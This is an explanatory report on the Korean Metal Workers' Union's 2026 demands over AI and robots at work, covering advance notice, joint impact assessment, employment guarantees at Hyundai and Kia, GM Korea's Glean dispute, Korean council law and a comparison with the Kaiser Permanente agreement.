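# The Korean Metal Workers' Union's 2026 demands on artificial intelligence at work

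## The union, the March 2026 vote and how Korean bargaining works

The Korean Metal Workers' Union (KMWU) is the largest industrial union in South Korea, with about 180,000 members in cars, shipbuilding, steel and related industries. In March 2026 it made artificial intelligence (AI) a core item in that year's talks with employers. It wanted companies to tell the union before bringing AI into production or personnel management, and to study with the union how the change would affect jobs and working conditions. Over the following months the union's leadership and its organisations at the large carmakers added demands about job guarantees, software that helps make personnel decisions, and the monitoring of workers.

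Much of the urgency came from robots. At the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group unveiled a production-ready version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The group plans to mass-produce Atlas at its new plant in the United States from 2028, both to sell it and to use it on its own assembly lines. Atlas is an example of physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world. In Hyundai's demonstration, the robot did a factory task called parts sequencing, in which it pulled parts from a rack, packed them into a kit and sent the kit down to the line. Park Sang-man, the KMWU's president, pointed out in a Korea Times interview, *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*, that many of Hyundai's subcontractors do this work today. So the people with the most to lose from this use of the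 robot are not formally Hyundai's employees. This is one reason why the AI demands became linked to another dispute of 2026, over the Yellow Envelope Act, the amendments to Korea's trade union law that widened who must bargain with whom.

### The KMWU and its rival

Korea has two national union confederations, and most organised metalworkers belong to one or the other. The KMWU belongs to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), which has more than a million members, according to *Labor, gov't launch consultative body as concerns rise over AI* (Jung, 2026). The KCTU has its own AI response team and opened a consultative body with the government in February 2026. The other confederation is the Federation of Korean Trade Unions. Its metal organisation is the Federation of Korean Metalworkers' Trade Unions (FKMTU), whose name foreign readers easily confuse with the KMWU's.

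The two unions are close in size but work very differently. In 2023 the KMWU had 183,631 members and the FKMTU had 176,904, together 13.2% of all union members in the country, according to Park Un's review of the industry's labour relations, *금속산업 노사관계 실태 분석 및 평가* (박, 2025). The KMWU, founded in February 2001, is a single union with local units. The FKMTU is a federation of separate company unions, each of which bargains for itself. It began as an industrial union in 1961. The military government dissolved its regional branches in 1980, and it reorganised as a federation the next year. It publishes bargaining guidelines every March but takes part in talks only where a member union delegates its bargaining rights. In 2024 it recommended a base-pay rise of 211,927 won a month. The company unions that answered its survey had, on average, asked for 181,323 won and settled for 104,150.

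The two organisations divide mostly by industry. The KMWU has most of the carmakers' unions and most of the unions at the large steel and shipbuilding companies, while the FKMTU has the chipmakers' unions and most of the parts makers'. POSCO is the main exception in steel. Its main union belongs to the FKMTU, though the KMWU also has members among its subcontractors' workers. According to *Korea* (2026), a report by IndustriALL, the global federation of industrial unions, 3,500 subcontract workers sent POSCO a proposed collective agreement through the FKMTU on 10 March 2026, the day the Yellow Envelope Act came into force, and POSCO acknowledged receiving proposals from both organisations. A headline about "the metalworkers" and POSCO can therefore refer to either body. The AI demands covered in this report are the KMWU's, and they have no direct force at Samsung Electronics or SK hynix,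 where much of Korea's AI money is made.

Park Sang-man, a former Hyundai Motor shop-floor worker, began a three-year term as head of the KMWU in January 2026. He told The Korea Times that April that "No AI deployment should happen without workers at the table." He denies that the union opposes technology, and argues that companies introduced earlier waves of automation through plant-level negotiations and joint safety measures but are now trying to skip that step. If they insist on doing so, he said, one may have to ask whether a "Luddite-style movement" is needed, a much stronger position than anything in the union's formal demands. During his term he aims to get AI safeguards into collective agreements across the union's industries. He also wants the law to recognise a union right to veto, or consent to, important AI deployments.

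### Who bargains with whom

A collective agreement is a binding contract between a union and an employer on pay, working conditions and procedures. The KMWU negotiates these agreements in a fixed order, starting with central talks for the industry, followed by group talks in each regional branch and then talks at individual workplaces.

The Korean Metal Industry Employers' Association represents employers at the central table. It obtained its permit from the labour minister in April 2006 for these talks. 박 counts 68 member companies in the 2024 round, half of them in and around Gyeongju, Daegu and South Chungcheong province. In that round, 18,773 workers, about a tenth of the KMWU, were eligible to vote on the outcome. The union's Hyundai Motor organisation alone had 39,638 members in 2026.

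Hyundai Motor and the other very large companies do not take part in the central talks. The KMWU otherwise organises by region, but it has company-level organisations, called chapters, at Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea, KG Mobility (formerly Ssangyong), HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the parts maker Mando. Each chapter negotiates with its company. 박 takes the existence of these chapters to mean that their employers do not join the industry talks and in effect bargain alone. This pattern continued in 2026. *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that wage talks had stalled at the three carmakers, and each was negotiating separately even though the workers all belonged to one union.

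This arrangement is awkward for AI demands, because an AI clause in the central agreement would leave out most of the union's members, including those at Hyundai. The central talks do run smoothly. In 2024 they took eleven rounds between 16 April and 16 July, and all five of the union's demands made it into the agreement. But some of those demands, such as a joint declaration on creating good jobs, require very little of an employer, and the companies that signed are not the ones with humanoid robots on order. The KMWU wants more employers to take part. Its 2024 demands for every workplace included one that the employer join the central and regional talks, and "revitalization of industry-wide bargaining" was again among its aims in July 2026, according to IndustriALL's *KMWU strike over subcontracted workers' bargaining rights* (2026).

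In the meantime, a set of common demands holds the system together. The union's leadership draws up some demands for all levels of bargaining and others for a particular level, and it marks each workplace demand as required or recommended. In 2024 the required demands included an "industrial transition agreement". The KMWU had signed its first such agreement in 2021, the first in Korea between an industrial union and employers, and it has kept the subject in its demands ever since. The 2026 AI demand looks like a more specific version of the same idea, that a company should negotiate over a change in production before making it.

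Pay is the clearest example of how chapters adopt and add to the union's common demands. In 2026 the KMWU asked for a flat increase in base pay of 149,600 won (about $98) a month, and Financial News (2026) reported the same figure as the Hyundai chapter's demand. Herald Business' *Union demands 150% bonus hike; management submits no counter-offer*, which covers a dispute at a single company, describes the rise as "a common demand" across the union but gives the figure as 140,000 won, probably because of rounding or a slip. Each chapter then adds what it thinks its own company can afford. Hyundai's added a performance bonus of 30% of net profit. The AI demands grew in the same way, with the chapters adding much more ambitious demands to a short common text from the union.

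### Wage rounds and full agreements

How far a chapter can get with an AI clause also depends on the year. Korean unions and companies negotiate pay every year, but they commonly reopen the rest of the collective agreement, which covers matters such as transfers, job security, working hours and committees, only every second year. A year in which they negotiate only pay is called a wage round. In the other years they renegotiate the whole agreement along with pay, and the union can propose new articles or changes to existing ones.

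Hyundai Motor almost certainly had a wage round in 2026. Herald Business reported that the company and the chapter met eleven times between 6 May and 12 June "to reach a wage agreement", and Choi (2026) reported that members voted on 31 August on a "tentative wage agreement". The press uses these terms loosely, however. Choi also calls the same deal a collective bargaining agreement, and The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Approves Strike Vote... Countdown to Securing Right to Strike* calls the same talks "wage and collective bargaining negotiations". The "separate demand package" of 12 items that the chapter put forward beside its pay claim also suggests a wage round, since such a package lets a union raise other matters while the main agreement stays closed. The talks also covered job security in the face of AI. According to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*,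 the chapter demanded protective measures and insisted that the company must not use AI as a tool to replace workers.

At Kia, the collective agreement itself was up for negotiation. *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push* (Kim, 2026) reported in May that the Kia chapter had settled its "2026 collective bargaining demands" and wanted a clause guaranteeing total employment whenever the company introduces new technologies, machinery or projects. The agreement seems to have been open at GM Korea too. *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns* (Kwon, 2026) places the chapter's demands in "wage and collective bargaining negotiations", but that phrase proves little on its own because reporters applied it loosely to Hyundai. The demands themselves are better evidence. The chapter wanted a joint say for union and management over the use of AI and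 a new committee to oversee automation at suppliers, and standing procedures like these naturally belong in a collective agreement.

The timing of negotiations gave the union the least room to bargain at Hyundai, the carmaker with the most advanced plans for humanoid robots. The Hyundai chapter could press for a written promise as part of the wage settlement, backed by the threat of a strike over pay. But a permanent article on AI, like the one Kia's chapter wanted, would ordinarily have to wait for Hyundai's next full renegotiation.

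The route to a legal strike is the same in either kind of year. If talks fail, the union applies for mediation by the National Labor Relations Commission, a state body. Mediation normally lasts ten days. The union may strike if the commission ends mediation because the two sides are too far apart, and if more than half of all members, not just of those voting, approve. At Hyundai, the chapter applied on 15 June, and the commission ended mediation after two sessions without proposing terms. By then, 37,348 of the 39,668 eligible members had taken part in the strike vote. Members vote again on any deal their negotiators reach. In 2024, members rejected the first deal at four of the five Korean carmakers, and each time the negotiators had to come back with more money.

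### The vote in March and what the union asked for

The KMWU's regular delegates' assembly deals with the year's demands. The 2024 list, for instance, comes from the papers of the 58th assembly. The 61st met on 3 March 2026 and must have adopted the AI demand, which newspapers reported nine days later. IndustriALL's report on the assembly gives no vote count and lists four priorities, none of which is AI. All four concern bargaining by subcontractors' workers: the repeal of a rule that makes the unions at a workplace choose a single representative, joint action along subcontracting chains, early victories that could serve as precedents, and a forum for bargaining with several employers at once. The omission suggests that AI did not dominate the union's year, though IndustriALL was writing about subcontracting and had little reason to mention anything else.

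The wording of the AI demand comes from *Mass Requests for Collective Bargaining Over 'Managerial Decisions' Threaten Physical AI, M&A*, a 12 March article in The Asia Business Daily, which produced the English version with the help of AI translation. The union wants to be "notified in advance if AI is introduced", whether a company uses it in the work itself or in managing staff. It also wants procedures under which the two sides "jointly evaluate the impact of AI adoption" on jobs and working conditions, "upon request". Notice would therefore be automatic, but the joint assessment would take place only if somebody, presumably the union, asked for it. An earlier paragraph of the same article leaves out the words "upon request".

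This is a modest text, with no employment guarantee and no veto, and it lets the employer go ahead after an unfavourable assessment. The chapters at Hyundai and Kia were already asking for far more. According to The Asia Business Daily, they wanted an immediate halt to all automation plans without job security, and they wanted Hyundai to abandon the Atlas plan. In April Park described a longer list of model clauses that the union was drafting for its chapters. In June about 10,000 union leaders rallied in Seoul to announce a strike for 15 July, and the union called for employment guarantees at car factories that are bringing in robots and AI, as reported in Stockopedia's *South Korea's metal workers' union plans to strike on July 15*.

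The table sets the AI demands beside those on pay and retirement from the same round.

| Demand | Content | Standing in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell the union before AI enters work processes or personnel management | Common demand, March | The Asia Business Daily |
| Joint impact assessment | Study effects on jobs and working conditions together, on request | Common demand, March | The Asia Business Daily |
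| Disclosure | Reveal the data and algorithms behind AI-assisted personnel decisions | Model clause in draft, April | The Korea Times |
| Human judgment | Do not let AI fully replace it | Model clause in draft, April | The Korea Times |
| Monitoring | No secret AI monitoring of workers without their consent | Model clause in draft, April | The Korea Times |
| Union consent | Legal right to veto or approve key AI deployments | Park's aim for his term | The Korea Times |
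| Employment guarantee | Protect jobs at car factories that adopt robots and AI | Union strike demand, June | Stockopedia |
| Total employment | Guarantee it whenever new technology comes in | Kia chapter's demand | Kim |
| Joint say over AI | Decide on AI use together; new committee on supplier automation | GM Korea chapter's demand | Kwon |
| Base pay | Raise it by 149,600 won a month | Common demand | IndustriALL |
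| Metal industry minimum wage | Set it at 2,608,040 won a month | Industry-wide demand | IndustriALL |
| Retirement | Extend the retirement age | Core item, March | The Asia Business Daily |

The pay claim was lower than the 159,800 won the union sought in 2024, but the minimum wage claim was steep. The central agreement had set the industry's 2025 minimum at 2,293,900 won a month or 10,150 won an hour, whichever comes to more. On the same monthly hours, the 2026 demand works out at 11,540 won an hour, nearly 14% higher than in 2025. On retirement, the union's 2024 list had recommended that workers stay on until they can draw the national pension. A later retirement age is worth little to a production worker who has already lost their job to a machine, which helps to explain why AI and retirement appeared together on the March list.

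## Advance notice and joint assessment of AI systems

The two demands in the KMWU's common text, advance notice and joint assessment, are harder to apply to a particular program or machine than they sound.

### What each demand would oblige a company to do

The employer would have to give notice before introducing AI into work processes or personnel management. "Work processes" would cover both a robot on the production line and a chatbot in the accounts department, while "personnel management" would cover software that helps with hiring, appraisals or shift schedules. The wording reported in the press doesn't specify how many days' notice is required or what the notice must contain, so a company could comply with a two-line email a few days before launch. It also includes no procedure for resolving disputes between the company and the union over whether a product is AI or ordinary software.

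In The Asia Business Daily's version, the joint assessment takes place only on request. Kwon, who described the same common demands in June, does not mention a request but adds that the assessment must come before the AI is introduced. The two versions are compatible if the company gives notice early enough for the union to request a study and for the study to finish, which is probably what the union intends. To be sure of this, a chapter would have to write a minimum notice period into its own agreement. It would also have to settle who pays for the study and whether outside experts may take part. The common demand includes no way to resolve a disagreement over the findings, so if managers conclude that a system will eliminate no jobs while the union's representatives expect it to eliminate forty, the company may go ahead.

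### Four rights that are easy to confuse

A union can have a right to be informed about a new system, to be consulted about it, to assess it jointly with management, or to decide jointly whether and how to use it.

| Right | What the employer must do | May it go ahead over the union's objection? | Korean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Tell the union what is coming | Yes | The KMWU's advance notice |
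| To be consulted | Hear the union's view and discuss it | Yes | Council talks on new technology |
| To assess jointly | Share information and study the effects together | Yes | The KMWU's joint impact assessment |
| To decide jointly | Obtain the union's agreement | No | The GM Korea chapter's demand on office AI |

The biggest difference is between joint assessment and joint decision, because only a right to decide jointly lets the union refuse an AI system. The legal veto that Park Sang-man wants would be a right of this kind. Weaker rights only let the union make the employer disclose more and wait longer, but they can still be worth having. In an ordinary consultation, management usually supplies the facts and the union reacts to them, whereas in a joint assessment the union helps establish the facts, so management's forecast of job losses is no longer the only one.

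The Korean words for consultation (*hyeobui*) and agreement (*habui*) look and sound alike, so they are easy to confuse, and English reports blur the distinction further. In Kwon's article on GM Korea, which the Herald produced with the help of AI translation, the union first wants the use of AI agents settled through "joint labor-management consultations". A paragraph later it wants "joint labor-management agreement", and then "prior explanation and consultation". These phrases describe three different degrees of power for the union. The demand for agreement is the most specific, since it concerns a named product, and it is the one that alarmed the industry.

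### What labour-management councils already provide

Korean law already gives workers part of what the union demands through labour-management councils. Under the Act on the Promotion of Workers' Participation and Cooperation, a workplace with 30 or more employees must have a council, with three to ten members from each side. Where a union represents most of the workers, its leader sits on the council and chooses the other worker members. Elsewhere, the workers elect all the worker members. The council meets every three months, and either side can demand an extra meeting in writing.

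Article 20 of the Act requires the council to discuss subjects including "introduction of new machinery and technologies", the general rules for transfers, retraining and dismissals for technological reasons, improvements to personnel systems, and equipment for monitoring workers. The list was written long before generative AI, but it seems to cover nearly any workplace AI system. Before a meeting, worker members may ask for documents on these subjects. Management must supply them unless they contain business secrets or personal information, an exception that could cover most of what a union would want to know about an algorithm.

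The duty to consult is weak, however. The employer needs the council's approval only for a shorter list in Article 21, which covers matters such as training plans, welfare facilities and the creation of joint committees. New technology is not on it. The Act provides for voluntary arbitration when the council cannot agree on something from the shorter list, or when its members disagree about a resolution they have already passed. There are fines of up to 2 million won for failing to hold regular meetings and up to 10 million won for failing to carry out a resolution, but none for installing a new system without consulting the council. (These details come from the English text of 2010. Lawmakers have amended the Act since, most recently with effect from December 2022.)

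A council can go further by passing a resolution on any matter in Article 20, including new technology, and the employer must then carry it out. Because each side has equal numbers, a resolution in practice needs management's votes. A council could therefore adopt the KMWU's whole procedure at its next meeting, but only if the employer agrees.

For them, the demand would add a few things to the law. The most important is timing, because Article 20 does not require the discussion to take place before a system is bought or launched. A company could comply by discussing a system at a quarterly meeting when it is already running. The demand would also require a study, whereas the council only has to discuss the system. The right would belong to the union, which matters at workplaces where only a minority of workers are members and the union does not choose the council members. Because the right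 would be part of a collective agreement, a company that ignored it would be breaking a contract.

The law is broader than the demand in one respect, because it covers "new machinery and technologies" whether or not they use AI. *한국GM, 생산 자동화 확대···창원공장에 로봇 16대 추가 도입* (황, 2026) reports that GM Korea will add 16 robots to the sealing work in its Changwon paint shop in the first half of 2027. If these are conventional robots that repeat a programmed movement, the KMWU's text would not oblige the company to mention them, but the council would still have to discuss them.

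### GM Korea: an office tool and a supplier index

The KMWU's chapter at GM Korea applied the common demands to a specific product, an AI platform for office work called Glean. The company introduced Glean in 2025 on instructions from its American headquarters. Glean pulls together data from Google Drive, Gmail, Slack and other tools, and lets staff build AI agents that search this data or carry out tasks with it. In the 2026 talks the chapter demanded that the company use Glean only with the union's agreement. It argued that AI used for "worker evaluations, productivity analysis or information gathering" could violate human rights and make jobs less secure.

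GM Korea replied that staff use Glean only for office support, such as searching internal information, and that it has no plans to replace production workers with AI. The assurance about production workers does little to address the chapter's complaint, because Glean is a tool for office staff and the complaint was about evaluation and information gathering.

The complaint had become more specific by November. Oh Min-gyu, who heads research at the labour institute Haebang and writes a column for the news site Pressian, took it up in *"우리 목소리 들어달라"는 AI 도입 기업들, 노동자 목소리부터 들어라* (오, 2026). He cites a newsletter from the chapter's office workers' branch, which objects that managers are checking how much employees use Glean. Oh reasons that a company able to count each person's use can also see what they used it for, and that it must want this for appraisals. He adds that the company neither bargained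 over the practice nor took it to consultation, which is serious if he is right, given what Article 20 covers. His inference about appraisals is weaker, because companies also count usage to decide how many licences to buy, and he offers no case of a usage figure appearing in an appraisal. But employees have no good way of finding out which explanation is true, and a joint assessment is supposed to give them one.

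The chapter's other AI demand at GM Korea concerned suppliers. GM has begun to score its suppliers around the world on an automation index called OAMI. (Kwon says the "O" stands for "Operations", while Oh says it stands for "Overall".) According to Oh, in March 2026 GM started sending suppliers a questionnaire on which they rate themselves from one to five. One means mainly manual work, two basic mechanisation, three semi-automation, four integrated automation, and five a "smart factory" that adapts by means of AI and data. The questions range from the purchase of raw materials to final delivery. Kwon reported that GM Korea had briefed its direct suppliers, and that the index would probably count in supplier evaluations starting with the development of the next vehicle model.

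A score like this could put as much pressure on a parts maker that wants to keep GM's business as an order to buy robots would, yet the parts maker's workers have nobody at GM to talk to about it. The chapter therefore proposed a "supply chain sustainability committee" that would meet twice a year to discuss supply chain issues. Its members would be GM Korea's management and union, the managements and workers of the suppliers, local governments and consumers. This would be fairly limited consultation, since the law already requires an ordinary council to meet four times a year, but the committee's value would lie in bringing these groups together.

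Kwon also reported the objection that the union is slowing a company that needs to become more productive. GM Korea began an 880 billion won ($572 million) modernisation of its plants in late 2025, and both Glean and the index are part of its efficiency drive. An unnamed carmaker official told the Herald that production costs in Korea have risen sharply compared with other manufacturing bases, and that falling behind on automation because of union opposition would weaken the country's position.

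The union side denies that it wants to stop the technology. In February, KCTU president Yang Kyung-soo said the opposition to Hyundai's Atlas robot was a call for enough deliberation, not an attempt to hold back technical progress (이준희, 2026, *민주노총 "현대차 아틀라스, 무조건 반대는 아니다…충분한 숙의 필요"*). Park Sang-man made a similar argument to The Korea Times and noted that Korea has the highest density of industrial robots in the world, at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The figure shows that Korean unions have not kept robots out, but it is poor evidence that they caused no delay, because it covers all of manufacturing, including chip plants where the KMWU has few members.

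The carmaker's official did not estimate how long these rights would delay a project, and the delay would depend on which right the union had. Telling the union about Glean a month ahead would have caused GM Korea almost no delay. An assessment might take weeks, and a requirement to agree could block the tool indefinitely. The objection is therefore strong against the chapter's demand but weak against the KMWU's common text. The dispute did not stop the company's automation. The 16 robots for Changwon came to light in October. Three months earlier, according to 뉴스토마토's *한국GM 노사, 임단협 잠정 합의…내년 3분기까지 신규 차종 배정* (2026), GM Korea had agreed in a tentative settlement to keep the union informed about the modernisation of its facilities.

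### The clause applied to Glean and to a robot cart

Suppose that GM Korea had signed the KMWU's common text before it introduced Glean. The procedure would have run roughly like this.

1. Headquarters tells GM Korea to adopt Glean. The tool changes how office staff do their work, so the duty to give notice applies. If managers can see individual usage, there is a good argument that the tool also enters personnel management.
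2. The company tells the chapter before the launch. A useful notice would name the departments, the data that Glean can reach, the tasks that its agents may carry out, and who can see the usage records. The common text does not require any of this detail.
3. The chapter asks for a joint assessment.
4. The two sides work out which tasks the agents will take over, what that does to workloads, and whether usage will count in appraisals. The company's claim that staff only search for information becomes something that the union can check.
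5. If they disagree, GM Korea may switch Glean on anyway. Under the chapter's stronger demand it could not.

Glean was in use before the union made its demand, which exposes a gap in the text. A duty that begins with the "introduction" of AI does not clearly cover a system that is already in use and later changes. Glean is easy to change because, as Oh explains, the company does not build its own language model. An outside model plans the search, Glean's search engine finds the material, and the model writes the answer, so the model can be swapped for another. An agent that only searches in March could be drafting staff reports by September without anyone introducing a new product. To cover such cases, a chapter would need its agreement to include substantial changes in what a system does, what data it uses or who sees its records.

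The Korea Times described a logistics centre attached to one of the country's biggest car plants, where a robot cart follows a digital map to fetch parts that a worker used to haul. According to the newspaper, nobody negotiated the change. Under the clause, the first dispute would be over whether a cart that follows a map counts as AI. The KMWU would say that it does, but the clause doesn't say who would decide.

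If the cart does count, the company must give notice before it arrives, and the union can ask for an assessment. This assessment would be more concrete than Glean's. The two sides would count the people who move parts on each shift and work out how many the carts would replace and where those people could go. They would also have to consider the remaining workers, who will share the aisles with moving machines and may have to keep up with them. If a subcontractor employs the people who move parts, the carmaker could give full notice to its own union chapter without telling anyone whose job is at stake. The subcontractor would not have to give notice either, because it did not introduce the carts.

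Here too the company could go ahead after a disagreement, but the assessment might have changed its legal position. The lawyer Kim Sang-yu explains the labour ministry's guideline of 3 September 2026 in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* (김, 2026). Under the guideline, an employer need not bargain over the decision to adopt AI, but bargaining can become compulsory once a change in working conditions is objectively foreseeable, for example because the company is drawing up a plan for transfers. A mere possibility is not enough. A joint study that estimates how many cart pushers will lose their posts, and when, looks much like the evidence a union would need. The demand for a study may therefore be worth more to the union than it seems, and an employer's lawyers have a reason to resist it.

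### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

Few unions have a detailed agreement on AI. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a survey of European service-sector unions, published in December 2024, in which only 20% had a collective agreement that dealt with AI and another 42% reported some discussions or negotiations. Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated one of the more developed agreements in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of them. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who describe the talks in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, sat in on an AI subgroup with 17 members from each side, which deliberated for more than 150 hours between May and August.

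The subgroup argued most about what it means to involve workers from the "inception" of a technology. The unions wanted to help define the problem that a tool should solve, while managers often thought the start of implementation planning was the earliest realistic moment. One manager warned that putting "inception" in a contract would lead to endless grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start all over the organisation and nobody could say afterwards whether workers had been involved early enough. The KMWU's phrase "in advance" could cause the same problem. Union members at Kaiser also asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use, but managers answered that this might not be feasible, since so many parts of the organisation buy their own. Such decentralised buying also makes advance notice difficult, because an employer cannot give notice of a tool it does not know it has.

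The final text does not use the word. It sets up a national task force of five union and five management members to discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets and make recommendations. It also strengthens more than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers so that they can propose uses for AI. Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI it will use to track productivity or performance, and disputes about this go through the procedures in the local agreements. Kochan and colleagues concede that the preamble, which contains the promises on ethics and employee voice, sets no clear, enforceable guardrails.

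The Kaiser agreement is long, but it mostly provides information and consultation. Its compulsory notice is narrower than the KMWU's because it covers only AI used for monitoring, and it does not require a joint study of each new system. Unlike the Korean text, however, it has a standing body that meets regularly and can follow a system after its launch. It also builds on an older agreement that protects Kaiser's workers against layoffs when technology changes. Because of that protection, job security hardly came up in the AI subgroup, and both sides were free to discuss design.

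The example calls for some caution. Before the talks, Kochan presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers, and Kaiser and the Alliance could review a draft of the study. The study is good evidence of how the parties reached a deal, but it does not yet show whether the deal works, because the task force had up to 120 days after ratification to start. The AI text survived two strikes over pay, one of which lasted four weeks. Kaiser then withdrew from national bargaining in February 2026, and in March the parties attached the AI text to each local agreement instead. They still have to work out how to rebuild the partnership that a national task force depends on.

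### Oh Min-gyu's case for hearing workers first

In November 2026 GM, JPMorgan, Pfizer, FedEx and other large American companies formed a council of AI "deployers" and told policymakers to listen to the firms that make AI work in practice. Oh replies, in the same column that discusses Glean, that employees are the ones who make it work. Call-centre agents accept, rewrite or discard the answers an AI system suggests, and when a more autonomous system fails, a person has to calm the customer and repair the damage. Delivery riders correct wrong map pins, find entrances missing from the app, and take the abuse when its time estimate is wrong. Workers therefore learn better than anyone which errors recur and when they become dangerous. Oh concludes that companies should listen to workers first, and should include AI's effects on safety, workload and stress in their workplace risk assessments and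 regular consultations.

Some research supports the general idea of involving workers. *근로자가 바라보는 일터혁신* (2023), a Korea Labor Institute feature on workplace innovation, argues that knowledge gained on the job is decisive in solving an organisation's problems, and that production workers' participation matters most for improving skills and job satisfaction. Using a 2007 survey of Korean workplaces, 김현동 and 이동진 (2010) found that where workers' representatives had more say in strategic decisions, work groups had more autonomy and programmes for worker participation were more active. These findings are associations from before modern AI and concern how firms organise work, so they do not show that a union's involvement makes a new system more productive. In a study of 285 workplaces, 이상민 (2004) starts from the premise that worker representation can help or hinder innovation, depending on how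 much power the representatives have. If so, evidence for consulting workers is not enough to support giving them a veto.

The call-centre agents and riders in Oh's examples know about the errors because they have already used the system. Their experience supports reviewing a tool like Glean some months after its launch, which the KMWU's common text does not provide for, more than it supports a study beforehand. Oh comes closer to a remedy in an earlier column, *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문* (오, 2026). It describes an agreement of about 30 pages that two American teachers' unions reached with the AI company Anthropic over Claude for Teachers, a version of its chatbot. Anthropic must carry out a privacy assessment before it adds risky new features, so assessments continue as the product changes. Anthropic does not employ the teachers, and Oh acknowledges that this is not a collective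 agreement in the legal sense, but he still recommends the method to Korean unions. He says that most AI clauses in collective agreements so far are abstract declarations, and that union members could draft precise rules from their own experience.

The case for a study beforehand is much stronger for the robot cart. The people who haul the parts may know which aisles jam at the change of shift and which racks are never where the map shows them, but nobody will ask them once the cart has replaced them. They also have little reason to share what they know if it helps the cart replace them. Kaiser's employees could discuss AI with protection against layoffs already in place, but the KMWU's common text offers no such protection.

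## Employment guarantees and union consent to robots

Before any humanoid robots arrived, the KMWU's chapters at Kia and Hyundai Motor wanted protection like that of Kaiser's workers. Kia's chapter asked for a guarantee of total employment, and Hyundai's insisted that no robot come in without its agreement.

### Atlas and where it will work first

Both chapters were reacting to Hyundai Motor Group's (2026) plans for its Atlas robot, announced at CES. Atlas would start work by 2028 at the Metaplant, the group's factory in the US state of Georgia, where it would sequence parts. It should move on to more complex assembly work by 2030, according to The Star's *Rise of the robots pits Hyundai's Atlas against Musk's Optimus* (2026). Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that the group plans to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by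 2028. The group wants 25,000 for its own car plants, and Kia's Georgia factory is due to get them next, in the second half of 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*.

Neither of those factories is in Korea. In mid-July Hyundai still had no date for bringing Atlas to its Korean plants, according to *第一场"人类大战人形机器人"，发生在汽车工厂* from the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). But the Metaplant gives Korean workers an idea of what could come. It opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, roughly one robot for every two people, whereas a conventional car plant has about one for every seven. Those robots mostly weld and carry things, while people still do the flexible assembly and quality checks, some of which Atlas would take over.

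Goldman Sachs estimates that about 10% of the roughly 90,000 manufacturing workers at Hyundai and Kia do sequencing and 40% do final assembly, a total of 45,000 people, according to Shin (2026), in *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest*. If one robot could replace two people by working two shifts, 25,000 robots would cover 50,000 jobs. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every robot keeps up with a person all day.

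### What the two chapters demanded

The Hyundai chapter responded on 22 January, "Not a single unit can be brought in without labor-management agreement" (translated by The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Hyundai's shares had jumped by as much as 80% in the two weeks after the unveiling, and the chapter said it did not know whether to laugh or cry. It warned members of "employment shocks" in a letter, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

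This warning to management left open what the chapter would agree to. Huxiu interprets it as a demand for the right to bargain first and to settle jobs, pay and transfers before the robots came, not for a permanent ban. That fits the words "without agreement", but it is hard to reconcile with the chapter's position in March, when it wanted Hyundai to drop the Atlas plan altogether. In the wage talks, the chapter made a milder formal demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

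Two other demands from the union's Hyundai chapter suggest what such a guarantee might contain. The chapter wanted regular employees to replace staff who retire or leave, and a fixed monthly salary for production workers regardless of their hours or output (Financial News, *We Want 30% of Net Profit*, 2026).

In June, according to Herald Business, Hyundai's negotiators replied that the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act already provide enough protection, and that it is too early to predict AI's effect on employment. The legal argument is weak, because a law on personal data does nothing for a worker whose job goes to a robot. The effect on employment is uncertain, but by then the group had announced how many robots it wanted and where they would start, and it could hardly have reached those numbers without some estimate of the work the robots would do.

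The Kia chapter wanted its employment guarantee to apply whenever the company introduces new technology, machinery or projects. This condition is much broader than the one in the KMWU's common text, because it would cover an ordinary welding robot or a new car model as well as AI. Kia would also have to consult the union each time, according to Financial News. The phrase "total employment" could mean that everyone now at Kia keeps a job or that the number of jobs stays the same.

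Kia's chapter also wanted the company to make batteries, motors and reducers (the gears between an electric motor and the wheels) in Korea, because the chapter feared that rising output at overseas plants would cost jobs at home. According to Kim, it also wanted notice of any overseas expansion and a rule that board decisions on investment, in Korea and abroad, require the union's agreement. These demands go well beyond robots, but they matter for job security because an employment guarantee does little for workers at a Korean plant that has nothing to build.

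In its previous round of talks, the chapter proposed a separate AI committee, and management answered that the employment stability committee could handle the subject, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*. The existing committee already discusses matters such as how much each plant or line produces. An industry insider remarked that a new committee would also give the union more posts for its officers. The 2026 clause would have gone further by requiring Kia to prevent job losses, which a committee can only discuss.

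### Three promises and a line of 100 workers

An employer that "guarantees employment" may be promising that it will not dismiss anyone, that its total headcount will not fall, or that workers it moves to other jobs will keep their pay and position.

Suppose a production line has 100 workers. Robots take over 40 of the posts, and 15 workers retire in the same year. The line now has 60 posts and 85 workers, so 25 workers have no post there.

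| Promise | What the company must do | Workers afterwards | New hires required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissals | Find other work for the 25, or pay them anyway | 85 | 0 |
| No fall in total headcount | Replace the 15 who retired and find work for 40 people away from the line | 100 | 15 |
| No loss of pay or position | Keep the pay and grade of everyone it reassigns | Not fixed | 0 |

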